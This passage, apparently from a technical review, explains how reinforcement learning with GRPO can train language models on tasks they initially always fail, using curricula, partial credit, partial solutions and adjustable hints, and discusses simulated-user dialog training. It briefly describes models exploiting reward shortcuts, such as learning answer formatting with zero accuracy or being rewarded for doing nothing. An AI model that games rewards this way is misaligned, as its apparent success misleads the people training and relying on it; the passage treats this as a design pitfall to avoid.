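| 5 branches, 5 points per path | Yes, about 85% success | Learned a search that also worked on larger graphs |
| 2 branches, 5 points per path | No | Often explored only two branches before answering |
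| 5 branches, 2 points per path | No | Looked up the target in the list, without searching |
| All three kinds | Yes | Learned to solve every kind in the mixture |

A model trained only on the graphs with five branches and five points solved about 65% of the hard graphs, which it had never practiced. At that rate, a group of five attempts almost always contains a success for GRPO to learn from. The graphs with two branches or two points had shortcuts, and the model learned those instead of a general search. Training on every available difficulty worked without requiring anyone to know which graphs would be useful.

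*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) found that adding easier mathematics problems to training reduced a model's improvement on hard ones. The hard problems were ones that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on 256 of these problems alone raised the success rate from 0.6% to 13.6%. The 0.6% starting rate shows that the model could occasionally solve some of them before this training. With 256 easier problems added, the final rate on the hard ones was 8.2%, and with about 1,000 added it was 2.2%. Part of the drop may be due to less practice on the hard problems, which made up only a fifth of the largest mixture.

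Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to ray interference, in which training keeps improving the tasks that already earn rewards in ways that hurt performance on the others. In an experiment with one easy and one hard problem, the easy problem slowed progress on the hard one much more when the two were unrelated than when they were closely related.

*LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) points out that under GRPO, a model can improve on a task it always fails only indirectly, when training on related tasks changes the weights they share. The small and large graphs require the same search procedure, so a change that helps with one is likely to help with the other. Two mathematics problems may have little in common, so training on one may not help with the other.

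### Partial credit as a warm-up

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a way to train a model that fails every attempt at first, without using easier tasks. They adapted puzzles from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players sort robots by the colored tape each robot carries. The model writes a short program in a language invented for the study. In the main experiment, the program had to accept any tape that contained a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue, and reject all others. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

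Sun and colleagues compared three rewards:

- **All or nothing.** The program earned 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The model made no progress.
- **Partial credit.** The reward was the share of tests passed. It rose for about 100 steps and then leveled off, with under 1% of programs fully correct.
- **Partial credit, then all or nothing.** After the switch, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps. It then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

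Each training step contained 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, or 768 in total. If only one program in 1,000 was fully correct after the warm-up, the 450 slow steps would still have contained about 350 successes. So the warm-up only had to make success rare instead of practically impossible. Each success could then make others more likely, and because the puzzles were closely related, a strategy that solved one could soon solve many. This would explain the long flat stretch and the sudden rise.

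The switch was necessary because partial credit rewards nearly correct programs almost as much as correct ones. A program that passes nine tests out of ten already earns 0.9, so fixing the last mistake adds only 0.1.

Stopping the run 400 steps after the switch would have made it look like a failure. But training was slow, with 1,000 steps taking about three days on 16 high-end processors. Sun and colleagues brought on the rise sooner by adding up to three earlier successes to later groups of attempts, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. Showing the model which tests it had failed and letting it continue also led to an earlier rise, but made training less stable.

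Another experiment used easier puzzles instead of partial credit. After some basic exercises, one model practiced recognizing repeated color patterns, while another practiced reading the colors as binary digits and comparing the numbers. The two sets of puzzles were about equally difficult, but only the model that had practiced patterns went on to master the target puzzles, which also required finding patterns.

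### Why did partial credit work here?

One explanation is that a model can learn from partial credit only if it can already earn some. The untrained model's programs passed different numbers of tests, so the attempts in a group received different rewards. VinePPO gave credit only for steps that changed the chance of complete success, and for the graph model that chance was zero at every step.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because whatever earns the partial credit must also bring the model closer to a complete solution. Sun and colleagues tried the same warm-up on a harder set of Manufactoria puzzles. The share of tests passed rose modestly and leveled off, but no program passed every test. The trained provers in the graph study also gave credit at many steps without producing a single success.

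Verma gives an example of credit that doesn't lead a model to correct answers. If a model can earn points for putting its answer in the required format, it may learn the format perfectly while its accuracy stays at zero. Verma's remedy is to count the format only when the answer is correct, but then every attempt in a group with no correct answers scores zero again.

The two studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the reward. A more direct test would give partial credit on the graph task, such as a reward for each correct point on the path before the first mistake.

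### Starting from part of a solution

A model that cannot solve a problem from the beginning may be able to complete a partial solution. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 mathematics problems on which an 8-billion-parameter model had failed 512 times. They kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each problem, then cut each solution off at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. The model practiced completing these partial solutions as well as solving the original problems. It was rewarded for the final answer but was not trained to reproduce the part it had been given.

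The success rate on the original problems ended more than 45 percentage points higher than with imitation followed by reward learning, when both methods used the same total computation, including that used to find the solutions. Even practicing only on the partial solutions eventually improved performance when the model started from the beginning of a problem. Solutions from a different family of models worked about as well as the model's own.

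Setlur and colleagues also prove that, on some tasks, ordinary reward learning needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the length of the solution, while practice from partial solutions needs only polynomially many. The reason is the same as for a phone call learned backward from its last action. If finding a solution takes at most $R$ attempts per problem, their bound on the reward still lost after $T$ updates contains a term of the order of

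$$\sqrt{\frac{\log R}{T}}$$

For this term to stay the same, a problem that takes a million attempts to solve once needs only twice as many updates as one that takes a thousand. But someone still has to make the million attempts or supply a solution.

Qu and colleagues gave the model the beginning of a human-written solution to each hard problem, using the shortest opening that allowed it to succeed at least once. They mixed the problems with openings and the original problems in equal numbers. After training, the model solved 42.5% of the hard problems without help in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 32.9% after ordinary reward learning. The openings also largely prevented the harm from adding easier problems. With about 1,000 easier problems in the mixture, the success rate per attempt on the hard problems was 14.0% with the openings and 2.2% without them.

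A model trained to imitate the full written solutions did much worse, succeeding on only 2.0% of attempts. Qu and colleagues explain that the human solutions were unlike the model's own reasoning, and imitating them disrupted that reasoning. They also tried telling the model not to repeat or rework any part of the opening. It then did better when given an opening but worse without one, so retracing the given steps seems to help the model learn to produce them unaided.

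A fixed hint becomes too generous as the model improves. GRPO needs the rewards within a group to differ, and for $G$ attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, their average variance is

$$\frac{G-1}{G}\,p(1-p)$$

This is largest when $p$ is one half. *AutoScaffold* (2026) concludes that no fixed hint can keep every task near this point throughout training.

In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, Beliaev (2026) therefore adjusts the length of the opening during training. The program shortens the opening when more than half of the attempts succeed and lengthens it when fewer do. Over roughly the last fifth of training, it withdraws the openings completely. On new mathematics problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 48.2% with this method, 36.2% with openings of fixed length and 30.1% with ordinary GRPO, all with the same training compute. With one unaided attempt at each, the model also solved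 about 17% of the training problems on which it had originally failed 16 times. It may already have been able to solve some of these occasionally, since 16 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 17%.

*Scaf-GRPO* (2025) instead puts hints in the instructions, at several levels of detail. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 37.3% on a test of difficult science questions, compared with 32.3% with ordinary GRPO. Somebody has to prepare good hints in advance, and the method mainly suits tasks with structured solutions and answers that can be checked reliably.

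### When are more attempts enough?

The waiting-time calculation for practice dialogs also applies to a language model's attempts. The last row of the table uses the odds of completing a five-action phone call by choosing randomly among 14 options at each turn.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 8 attempts | In 64 attempts | In 512 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
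| 5% | 34% | 96% | Almost certain | 59 |
| 0.5% | 4% | 27% | 92% | About 600 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 5% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 537,824 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | About 1.6 million |

Moving attempts from easy tasks to hard ones produces more successes on the hard tasks, but using larger groups does not if the total number of attempts stays the same. Suppose a batch contains 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, with eight attempts at each, and attempts at the hard ones succeed 0.5% of the time. The batch will average 0.8 successes on hard tasks. If the program makes only two attempts at each easy task, it can make 32 at each hard one, and the average rises to 3.2. But if attempts at the hard tasks succeed once in a million times, even 32 attempts at each will produce a success only about once in 1,600 batches.

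The experimental results are consistent with this calculation. When Setlur and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 64, ordinary reward learning still improved only slowly on their hard problems. Beliaev doubled the group size and halved the number of updates to avoid increasing the total computation. The success rate rose only from 30.1% to 31.7%.

Qu and colleagues also tried to make the model's attempts more varied, but this did not help either. A bonus for less predictable word choices made the output increasingly random without increasing the number of problems the model could solve. When they rewarded the model for at least one success per group of attempts, instead of for the group's average, it solved fewer problems than with ordinary training.

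### What a simulated user adds

The comparisons above come from puzzles, mathematics, science questions and code, where the model works alone. Saito's curriculum overcame a total failure in a dialog system, but that system was not a language model. Training a dialog system with a simulated user also complicates each remedy.

More attempts take a lot of computation because another language model may have to write the user's side of every dialog. If 0.5% of attempts succeed, it takes about 600 dialogs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. If the user speaks ten times in each dialog, the second model would have to write 6,000 replies.

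To start halfway through a dialog, the program has to restore the database to its state at that point and give the simulated user both its original instruction and the conversation so far. The user may then reply differently than in the recorded dialog, so an opening that once led to success may not do so again. The system also gets no practice at asking for anything the user has already said in the opening. Shortening the opening over time, as Beliaev does, would let the system practice those questions.

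A hint can remove the need to ask the customer a question. If the instructions contain a reservation number that the system should have requested, the system can complete the task without asking, but it fails again once the hint is gone. A hint can also hide a faulty simulated user. If the user never reveals a necessary detail, a hint that supplies it makes the task appear learnable, although no system could complete it unaided.

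Partial credit should count only the database entries that need to change and subtract points for wrong changes. An airline database with 2,000 reservations is almost entirely correct before the system does anything, so rewarding the share of correct entries would favor doing nothing. If a customer wants to change a flight and add a bag, each completed request could earn half a point. Switching later to an all-or-nothing reward would keep the system from completing only the easier request.

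A system can learn shortcuts from easier dialogs, just as happened with the graphs with two branches. If the user in every easy dialog volunteers all the details, the system can succeed without learning to ask for them. Easier tasks should therefore involve fewer requests but still require the system to ask questions, look things up and confirm changes before making them.
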